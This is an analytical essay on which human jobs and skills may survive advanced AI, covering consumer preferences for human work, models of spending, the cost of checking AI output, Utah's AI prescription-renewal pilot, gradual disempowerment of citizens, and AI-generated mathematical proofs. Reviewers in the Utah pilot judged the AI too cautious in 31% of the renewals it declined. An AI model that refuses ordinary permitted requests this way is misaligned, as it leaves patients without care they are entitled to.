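The wages in Restrepo's model depend on what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. That assumes buyers care only about the result. If they also care who does the work, a machine can't supply what they want, however cheap computing power becomes. For example, a family may want a eulogy from the priest who knew the deceased, even if a machine could deliver a perfect one.

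In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "preference limits" on automation for cases where people want work done by a person. These might include care, teaching, worship, live performance, sport and hand-made goods. People have several reasons for this preference, and better machines would weaken some of them more than others.

### Why people want a person

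Sometimes people want the relationship itself. Susskind distinguishes understanding someone's emotions from feeling them. AI can already understand emotions, often better than people can, but he sees no progress toward machines that feel them and expects none unless machines become conscious. A dying patient may want someone to share the grief, and good advice can't replace that. But Susskind warns that people often confuse the usual way of getting something with the thing they want. When shops replaced friendly cashiers with automated checkouts, many customers turned out to want only to pay.

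People seem to value AI less in personal matters. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median participant would pay $8.99 a month for AI help at work but only $2 for emotional support. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) describes four experiments in which an AI representative either made small talk about the flu season or went straight to business, and the small talk backfired.

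Rarity is another reason. The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, describes several experiments on it in *What will be scarce?* (2026). People offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it, even though the buyers were anonymous and couldn't show off. In another experiment, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy, and 21% more for an AI-made one. Imas later told Patel that exclusivity made no difference to the AI print, so the size of the gap is unclear. Rarity also protects famous artists better than artists in general, because a unique print is less special when a million people sell unique prints.

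People may also want a person to do the work because they trust a person more than a machine. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. This reason depends on how well machines perform. Someone who wants a human driver for safety should change their mind once machines crash less often than people, unless the law requires a person.

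People like to watch others do difficult things. Susskind expects a race between two humanoid robots to attract far less interest than one between the best human athletes.

### Chess after the machines

Chess is the best test of whether that interest survives, because machines overtook people long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments would continue, and whether people would still play at all. He put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team. But the machines improved until a human partner no longer helped. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in a day and beat the best existing program without losing any of their 100 games.

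Ordinary chess did well anyway. Susskind quotes a 2022 *New York Times* report that the game hadn't been so popular since the 1972 world championship. People still pay to watch Magnus Carlsen, although a phone can play better than him. This is good evidence that interest in human achievement can last for decades after machines surpass it.

Chess is poor evidence about jobs. Very few players earn a living from it, and most spend money on it. One broadcast can reach any number of viewers, so a bigger audience mainly benefits the top players. Chess moves also have no use outside the game, whereas a company that needs its accounts done wants them to be correct and has no reason to pay extra to watch a person do them.

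Even taken together, such entertainment is a small part of the economy. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Phil Trammell, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%.

### What people pay when they know

Most people say they prefer human work when researchers ask them. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it.

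Experiments with real money have had different results. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They let half the readers believe that Brown had written it and told the other half that ChatGPT had. They stopped the story halfway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

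Readers who thought AI wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, and found it less authentic and more predictable. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and neither difference was statistically significant. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same under either label. The design may understate the preference, because participants had already read half the story and wanted to know how it ended, while some of them might never have started a book with "AI" on the cover.

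Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, went further and let people compete with AI for customers. Amateurs and creative professionals redesigned simple computer games over three rounds by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI model produced other games by sending the same agent a single instruction, without testing the result. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the original.

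In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Buyers also offered less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human designers either. Before seeing the AI's ideas, both amateurs and professionals had predicted that their own games would sell for more than the AI's.

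AI wrote the code for both sets of games, however, so the "human" games were those whose ideas a person had chosen. Buyers who value craftsmanship had little reason to pay extra for them. Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt that the result extends to markets dominated by stars, such as music.

People who prefer human work may not choose it when it is unlabelled. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were by people or AI. The median person got 60% right. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. It seems that either liking a picture makes people think a person made it, or thinking a person made it makes them like it. Yet the two most popular favourites were by AI, and 47% of those who most disliked AI art chose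 an AI picture as their favourite.

A reliable label might therefore help human artists, but the effect may depend on whether people compare their work with AI's. Columbia Business School describes research in which people valued human-made art more highly when they saw it beside work labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI.

Human creators are also at a disadvantage on price, because a reader who values two stories equally will choose the cheaper one, which will almost always be the AI's. This evidence suggests that the human label adds little to the price of cheap digital work by strangers, and more to the price of a unique physical object. The experiments are much weaker evidence about nurses and teachers, who form relationships with the people they serve, as the designer of a one-minute game does not.

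### Spending that moves towards people

Imas thinks demand for human work will grow as AI makes other things cheap. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with fewer than 2% now. As food became cheaper, people spent the money they saved on other things because they could eat only so much. Imas cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices.

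Imas expects the next shift to favour what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that are worth more because a person is involved. Richer households already spend a larger share of their budgets on things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop.

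Trammell gives a simple formula for how this could happen, and for how it could fail. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods per person, L the amount of human services, and N the range of things that machines can make. A person's satisfaction is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

People get less from each extra unit of anything they already have. If prices match what one more unit is worth to buyers, human services receive this share of spending:

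Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + Ke^(−K/N))

Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow. The result then depends on whether machines make more of the same things or keep inventing new ones:

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share spent on people if N stays at 1 | Share spent on people if N grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |

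The 50% starting point is arbitrary, but the two columns move in opposite directions. In the first, people have all the machine-made goods they could want, so they spend the rest of their money on work done by people. In the second, they always find new machine-made goods to buy.

Trammell thinks human services are more likely to keep a small share of spending than to take nearly all of it. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that singers would eventually receive almost all spending, because people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts. But people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones, and singers' share stayed close to zero. Human services also take time to enjoy, so someone who could spend the evening on astonishing machine-made entertainment might skip a human concert even if it were free.

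Imas replies that his claim is narrower. He accepts that labour's share of income may well fall, but expects the relational sector to remain a substantial part of the economy. Trammell answers in a comment on the essay that rich and poor people today choose from the same goods, so comparing them can't show what people will buy once AI has invented new ones. This is a strong objection to forecasting from today's household budgets, but it doesn't show that demand for human services will disappear.

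### Enough work for most people?

Imas says nearly 50 million Americans work in education, care, hospitality and similar services. That is less than a third of the workforce, and many of these people have their jobs because machines can't do the work yet. Imas told Patel that economists don't have the data to say which jobs customers would pay to keep human.

The personal part of a job may also be small. Imas gives the example of a doctor who delivers a diagnosis and supports the patient while AI does everything else. If those two tasks take up a quarter of a doctor's week now, patients would need four times as much of that care to keep the same number of doctors in full-time work. Some patients would welcome longer appointments, but probably too few to fill that time.

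Customers also need an income. Patel points out that the machines people buy from don't buy coffee from human baristas. Suppose people spend 10% of their income on each other's services and the rest on machine-made goods. Every $90 they receive from investments or transfers then supports $10 of wages. In a very rich economy, wages of $10 in every $100 of income might be a good living, but only if the other $90 reaches more than a few people. A preference for human work could plausibly keep tens of millions of people in work, but it would employ most people only if they wanted far more of each other's time than they buy now.

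People's preference for a human might also change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whatever they had originally wanted. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with AI shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

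The human listeners in the short experiments were other participants, so the experiments compared AI with strangers, not with friends or trained counsellors. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that emotional support is safe from automation. Chess suggests that audiences will keep watching people compete, but lonely people who try a machine may find it good enough.

### Activities that keep their point

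An activity can be worth doing even if nobody will pay for it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where technology can do everything better than people can. He argues that many free-time activities would lose their point along with jobs, because they also aim at a result. Exercise would lose part of its purpose if a pill kept everyone fit, and so would much of parenting if a robot were better at raising a happy child.

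Other activities keep their point because doing them oneself is part of the goal. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so putting it there by hand or having a machine hit it wouldn't achieve the goal. Bostrom uses the term "artificial purposes" for goals that people adopt for the sake of the activity. He thinks some other purposes could also survive when it matters who does them, such as honouring a dead relative or keeping up a tradition. People don't need a further purpose to value pleasure and beauty.

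Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment offers a little evidence for this distinction. More than 80% of their designers were at least moderately proud of their games. After watching AI design a game by itself, they became slightly less proud of their own, but their enjoyment of designing didn't change significantly, even though they had learned that nobody needed them to do it.

A critic can reply that being needed matters most. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that work gives people structure, identity, social connection, status and a way to contribute. A golf club can provide most of these, but nobody depends on a golfer's score. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier is also sceptical of the growing consensus that relationships will be what remains. She suggests that people who realise what this means will give "two cheers for the American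 work ethic".

Bostrom's defenders could answer that people can also need each other within activities they have chosen. For example, a choir that has decided to sing without machines needs its tenors. But it needs them only because of that decision, whereas today's patients need nurses regardless of what anyone decides.

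## Roles kept for people by institutions

Institutions, as well as customers' preferences, can keep people in jobs AI could do. A hospital may need a doctor to check the AI's work or to answer for it in court, and the law may allow only a doctor to sign off on it. These roles last only as long as some institution needs a person in them. Their future depends partly on how well AI can check its own work and on who can change the rules.

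### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini and colleagues base a theory of the whole economy on the gap between doing work and checking it. In their model, the cost of doing a task with AI falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost for a person to check the result is

cost of a check = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's pay, S is the checker's experience, and t is the time before anyone can see whether the work was good. A programmer learns of a coding error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing. The formula includes the whole wait in the cost, even if the checking takes an afternoon, because the checker stays responsible until the outcome is clear.

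Hiring a better expert doesn't always make checking cheaper. Someone with twice the experience needs half the time, but if they charge three times as much, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues think top checkers' pay could rise in this way. They sort work into four zones, shown here with an example of each:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
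| **Cheap for AI to do** | Safe industrial zone: a short program with good tests | Runaway risk zone: a company's ten-year strategy |
| **Expensive for AI to do** | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: reconciling two feuding business partners |

The main concern is the runaway risk zone. For example, an AI-written strategy might improve every quarterly figure and still ruin the company in the sixth year, and firms would be tempted to use it anyway because it cost almost nothing.

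Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that people are necessary, so the model isn't evidence that they will remain so. Its equations multiply measurable work, which AI can do, by unmeasurable work, which only people can do. Output is therefore zero without human time, however good the AI is. But Catalini and colleagues expect the human part to shrink as people find ways to measure more of it.

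### Can AI do the checking?

Companies will try to save money by having one AI system check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because systems trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose AI gets 2% of cases wrong and a checking AI misses one mistake in ten. If the systems' mistakes are unrelated, 0.2% of cases are still wrong after one check and 0.02% after two. But if half of the original mistakes are ones that every similar system would make, the checks miss all of those, so 1.1% of cases are still wrong after one check and 1.01% after two.

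A human checker who could catch the shared mistakes would be well worth paying. But a model that another company trained on different data might catch them too, and people also share blind spots. Most doctors in a country, for example, learn from similar textbooks. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared mistakes are a large problem but don't measure how large. Their argument is a good reason to use checkers that differ from one another, but a weaker reason to expect that one of them will always be a person.

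Computer-checked proof avoids the problem differently. A proof checker applies fixed logical rules, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. People can then rely on a result without understanding how AI found it.

People still have to make sure that a proof is about the right thing. A payment system could be proven never to pay the same invoice twice and still pay a fraudulent one. Someone has to think of fraud and work out what "fraudulent" means in terms a computer can test. For most questions in medicine, law and management, nobody has written down a statement whose proof would settle them.

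People who check AI's work also help make themselves unnecessary, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When a lawyer corrects a contract that AI drafted, the correction can become training data for the next model. Lawyers as a group might be better off withholding their corrections, but a lawyer who refuses to sell them loses the fee, and a competitor sells similar ones.

### Learning to check without doing the work

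Catalini and colleagues' model also shows how much expertise could be lost if AI takes over the junior work on which people learn to check. In the model, expertise grows with study and practice, and fades without them. If both stay constant for long enough, expertise settles at a level proportional to

study^γ × practice^(1 − γ)

where γ (gamma) is small for jobs that people learn mainly by doing. If γ is 0.3 and AI takes over 90% of the work that trainees used to practise on, expertise eventually falls to 20% of its old level. If trainees swapped all their real practice for the same number of hours in a simulator, and each hour taught them half as much, it would fall to 62%.

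Simulators may get much better, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to help build them, but someone would still have to pay for them. A law firm could afford to train juniors because clients paid for the documents the juniors reviewed, whereas reviewing simulated documents brings in no revenue. Catalini and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of robotic surgery in which trainees resorted to "shadow learning" to acquire skills that their official training no longer taught.

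How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. A 40-year-old expert can keep checking work for another 25 years, so a serious shortage of experts might not appear until the 2040s or later. If AI could reliably check its own work by 2035, few people would notice the missing experts. The shortage would be worst if AI took over junior work soon but needed decades more to learn senior work.

### Someone to hold responsible

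Responsibility for work is separate from skill at checking it. A patient can sue a doctor for carelessly prescribing the wrong drug, and a licensing board can end the doctor's career. Courts can ban a company director from running companies. Judges usually can't be sued over their rulings, but a higher court can overturn those rulings, and most countries can remove a judge for misconduct. An AI system has no savings, licence or liberty to lose, so it can't be penalised in these ways.

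Liability also creates demand for checking, because it determines how much of the cost of a mistake falls on the company. Suppose a $200 check prevents an average of $400 of harm. A company that expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm avoids only $100 in liability by checking, so it will skip the check. If courts made the company pay for more than half of the harm, it would check even without a rule specifically requiring a human reviewer.

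This protects fewer jobs than it may seem to. If victims mainly want compensation, an insurer can provide it. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by selling insured results, and the best experts to gather in a few firms with enough money to cover large losses. Such a market might protect patients and clients well while leaving most of today's professionals without work.

People are harder to replace in roles where they can be jailed or lose a licence. But one director can sign for the work of 10,000 AI agents, and if the director has no time to check any of it, the company is paying them only to take the blame.

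### Rules that require a human decision

In the United States, state and federal laws let only licensed medical professionals prescribe drugs. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes an exception in Utah, where a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled renewals for about 190 common drugs since January 2026. The chatbot operates under a state programme that can waive laws for promising AI products. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, addictive drugs and changes to treatment.

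The human role is supposed to shrink in stages. At first a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. Later Doctronic will review 10% of cases, and after that only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

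At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals in every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve. If doctors reviewed only a tenth of cases, they would see about two of those 22. Reviewers also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

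Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and 11 of them asked the state to stop it. The state continued it and set up a joint working group with the board. A temporary waiver set aside a restriction that had lasted more than a century, although doctors were still authorising every renewal in the first stage.

A legislature can also keep a human role but make it smaller. Until February 2026, Britain banned most fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced a system that Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as more permissive and based on safeguards. A lender can now refuse a loan automatically in many more cases, as long as the applicant can find out about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene. If one applicant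 in 50 asks for a person, the lender needs staff to review only 2% of its decisions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records.

These rules apply only when there is no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that a minister can define by regulation if Parliament approves. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the public sector, says human review must be more than a token gesture. But for the intelligence services, the Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Apparently, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an official could have objected to it, even if that official never objected to any.

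The European Union still has a general ban of the older kind, but AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants to move away from it.

### Why governments have needed people

Some official roles are worth keeping for people even if AI makes fewer mistakes, because people can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officials to falsify an election result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that dependence on people may have done more than elections to make governments serve the public.

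Governments have depended on people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education under autocratic governments helped bring about democracy two generations later.

They think AI could weaken this dependence. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens' education. Automated police and weapons wouldn't refuse orders, and AI surveillance could help the state break up protests before they grew. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, they might become too complicated for citizens to challenge. Nobody would have to plan this, because companies and ministries would hand work to AI when it was cheaper or better, and any that held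 back would lose out to the rest.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer populations and worse government than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil has little reason to invest in its people, and Drago and Laine expect the same of one funded by AI. Parents may well want human teachers, but if Drago and Laine are right, that demand may not keep teachers in work, because a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

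The Intelligence Curse compares AI weapons to bronze ones. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron later let rulers arm much of the population, and the paper reports that power then spread and inequality fell. On this view, AI weapons could concentrate power in a small elite again, because a few people could control an army without needing anyone else to join it.

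### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea is a good example of what Drago and Laine fear. The country received just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, but most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle controlled the money. In 2010, 109 of every 1,000 infants died.

Norway is the best example for those who think that votes, property and law can last after the economy stops needing people's work. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable courts and little corruption. It put its oil income into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

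This is encouraging for existing democracies, but no oil state is a full test of the argument. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, but Norwegians pay much of the rest in taxes, and they still do the country's work and staff its courts and army. Pensioners are a closer test in one respect, because governments pay them even though they do little paid work. They vote, own property and have legal claims to their pensions. But the workers who support them expect to grow old and be supported in turn, and people who depended on AI systems would have no such reciprocal relationship with them.

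Oman had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea and was also an autocracy, but its child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt can push rulers of such states to provide welfare. If that explains Oman, people can have leverage without being economically useful, though AI surveillance and weapons might take that leverage away.

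In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and ignore how people organise against changes they dislike. Fear of advanced AI might cause major conflict before such AI even exists. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which people lose power with little resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

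Timing may be decisive, because people have more bargaining power while governments still need them. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to. The same reasoning applies to giving everyone a stake in capital, the policy that Growiec and colleagues favour. Shares are worth only what courts will enforce, so spreading ownership protects people only if they also keep their legal and political rights.

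### Civic abilities and who needs them

If people come to depend on institutions more than on their own wages, the abilities that keep those institutions honest become more valuable, though much of that value won't appear in anyone's pay. Ruan lists trusted institutions and legitimacy among things that may stay scarce after AGI.

One such ability is judging expert claims, including claims by AI. Legislators voting on an AI-drafted bill can't check every clause, but they can ask who controls the system, what evidence would show that its advice was wrong, and whether a differently trained system agrees. Jurors, journalists and board members need this ability too. An ordinary voter gains little personally from learning it, because one vote rarely decides an election. But if few voters have it, officials can do a lot wrong without being held to account, so schools have good reason to teach it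 to everyone.

Negotiation is most useful while people still have something to withhold. Unions, professional bodies and legislatures can bargain now over taxes, ownership and which decisions must stay with a person. Utah's doctors didn't stop the prescription programme, but their protest got them a place in the discussions about it. AI can help prepare for such talks and may conduct some of them, but the people it represents still have to decide what they are willing to give up.

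Holding office can't replace paid work for most people because there are too few posts. Many more people could serve on juries, local councils and school boards. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that a shortage of citizens' time has always limited self-government, and that automation could free that time, although institutions would determine what it was used for. According to *Agentic Inequality* (2025), AI agents that draft policies and run campaigns could also strengthen grassroots groups, but could give more influence to people who already have power. Someone with a weak agent, or none, might struggle even to claim a benefit if the government designed its services for agents.

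Police officers, soldiers and civil servants need to recognise an unlawful order and be willing to refuse it. Their refusal protects the public only if the government can't give the order to a machine instead, so it matters which of their powers the law reserves for people.

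## What has happened to skills in mathematics, software and other jobs

Human skills might keep their value because AI can't do certain tasks, a machine would cost more, customers want a person, or an institution requires one. Mathematics and programming have already changed enough to test some of these ideas. In most other jobs the changes are smaller, and the best evidence comes from payroll records.

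### Mathematics when proofs are cheap

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than today's methods do is as hard as finding it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that she couldn't read OpenAI's paper without AI, and that GPT-6 Astra had pieced together some of its central claims for her from passages scattered throughout.

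In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the computer-checkable version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long. Reading it at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take nearly five years of working days. Three days after the news of that proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that the complexity classes VP and VNP are different, a question that researchers had treated since the late 1970s as an easier first step towards the P versus NP problem.

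Finding a proof for a well-known open problem used to be a very rare skill, and it no longer is. The mathematician Terence Tao told a Harvard audience that people had lived for millennia in an era of "proof scarcity", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. He also said that mathematics is one of the hardest subjects for people but almost the easiest for AI. That fits Moravec's paradox and counts against the expectation that the most difficult skills will be the safest.

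*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, gives one of the clearest accounts of what is left for people to do. It appeared on the same day as the two VP and VNP proofs. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, such as length. For decades, nobody had a method that could find one in time proportional to the size of the network without using random choices. One existing method achieved that running time with random choices, and another missed it by a tiny factor.

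Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three authors as saying that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then carefully verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Researchers normally want credit for their ideas, so their account is good evidence that the model did supply the main ones.

AI contributed less to *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026), which is about how many separate spanning trees a network can contain. In an earlier version, the authors found almost k trees that satisfied two bounds. GPT-6 Astra suggested that all k were possible and offered an approach. The authors examined it but then developed a proof with a substantially different structure. They also used ChatGPT to help check their proofs, and take responsibility for the final results.

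In both cases people checked the proof and put their names to it, but some of this work may be needed for longer than the rest. The two proofs about VP and VNP came with versions in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, which Aaronson says certify them to a higher standard than journals normally demand. Where such a version exists, people mainly need to check that it states the right theorem. Simplifying a proof remains valuable as long as people want to understand it, though AI may learn to do this too. Signing the paper is an institutional role, because it gives journals and universities someone to hold responsible. These three tasks therefore fit three of the four views.

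Lists of skills that AI can't replace can go out of date quickly. On 31 October, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quoted a statement from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences about the human work that would remain essential, including finding promising questions, judging whether AI's results are reliable, and "providing key ideas". Just over three weeks later, Khanna and his colleagues reported that AI had provided the key ideas in their own work.

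### Asking questions and opening fields

Someone still has to decide what to prove, and in August 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that this decision matters more than proof itself. Machines have already taken over numerical calculation, on which eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives, and over the last 40 years software has largely taken over the manipulation of formulas. Ord expects that automating proof would similarly leave people with deeper work.

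Ord mainly argues that there are far too many possible questions to try them all. More mathematical statements could fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that took a microsecond to prove each true statement would not reach most of the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Adding a good judge of questions wouldn't solve this, because the machine would still have to generate them all first. Mathematicians must therefore have some way of going almost directly to the important questions. Ord finds very little evidence about whether AI can do this. There is no good test of this ability, so AI companies also lack a clear signal to train on.

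He also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem that answers it, except for one bit, the yes or no. That is correct, but it measures length, not difficulty. By this measure, the answer to the question Bernhard Riemann raised in 1859 adds one bit, although it took 167 years to find.

Ord values new fields of mathematics even more than good questions. Probability theory, for example, let people ask questions that nobody could have stated before. He points out that someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved or higher-dimensional space to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

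The proofs since August show little about AI's ability to ask questions, because people had posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and the question about VP and VNP long before AI answered them. There are small signs of that ability. GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger theorem about spanning trees than its human users had proved, and Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof introduced a completely new kind of code. Neither comes close to founding a field like probability theory, but Ord accepts that AI may learn to do that too, perhaps very quickly.

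Even if people keep this advantage, they may not earn much from it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a warning from Tao that AI is using up the supply of good open problems. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project can develop. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas with one another. Good questions would then be scarcer and more valuable, but much of the reward might go to whoever had enough computing power to answer them first.

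### The case for more mathematicians

Some researchers think AI increases the need for mathematicians. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this case in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), a September guest post on Tao's blog. He expects AI to produce ideas faster than any person can absorb them. He wants many groups of researchers to each spend a term or a year understanding those ideas, with AI's help.

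Sahai's example is an AI that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on principles nobody has used before. Engineers could not rely on decades of experience with similar plants. A safety proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant, so someone would have to judge how well the model matched reality. He wants communities of people to understand why the design works before anyone builds it. He calls these communities a "deployable intellectual reserve" that society could call on for any important discovery.

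If five people spent a year on each of the 372 results OpenAI released in October, that release alone would take 1,860 person-years of work.

A good objection is that Sahai states a value without showing that human understanding is needed. He accepts that involving people doesn't automatically improve a technical decision, and that AI may prove safety guarantees more reliably than people can. If AI also became better at judging whether the model matched reality, having people who understood the plant might not make it safer. Sahai takes this possibility seriously, but answers that people should not let such important decisions rest on reasons that no human community understands, because human agency is a fundamental value. Many people would agree, but they might be satisfied with a few hundred experts who studied only the riskiest projects.

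Sahai also considers the objection that society will need fewer mathematicians because AI will help each one understand more. He replies that deep understanding takes time, and each person can do only a limited amount. This reply supports a larger profession only if society wants people to understand a large share of what AI discovers. His argument is stronger as a reason for governments to fund such experts, or to require their approval, than as a prediction that employers will want more of them.

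Tao's view overlaps with this one. In *Math 2.0* (2026), he criticises the emphasis on using AI to solve open problems as excessive, and proposes using it to support the mathematical community. At Harvard he said that the way AI solves problems doesn't produce human understanding, and that AI still can't write a good textbook. He also suggested that mathematicians could use AI to test a single method on a thousand problems, which would otherwise take a thousand graduate students. That would greatly help the study of methods, but it might also remove work that graduate students learn from. Tao lets AI do most of his coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself. He does so because of which skills he wants to keep, so his choice doesn't show that AI would do the mathematics worse.

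How many mathematicians keep their jobs depends partly on what those jobs are for. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, asks other theoretical computer scientists to work out why society has been paying them, which might be to discover new knowledge, spread it, teach students to think computationally, or solve problems for industry. A university that mainly wants new theorems could soon get many of them from AI, but one that mainly wants teaching will need lecturers for as long as students want to learn from people. Canonne also quotes Omer Reingold, another computer scientist, who tells senior academics that contemplating the end of their profession from a secure job is a privilege; their junior colleagues have much more to lose.

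### Programmers and other young workers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that programmers are also shifting from producing work to choosing and checking it. The clearest evidence of how this affects jobs is in who still gets hired.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compares how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

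| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35 to 40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
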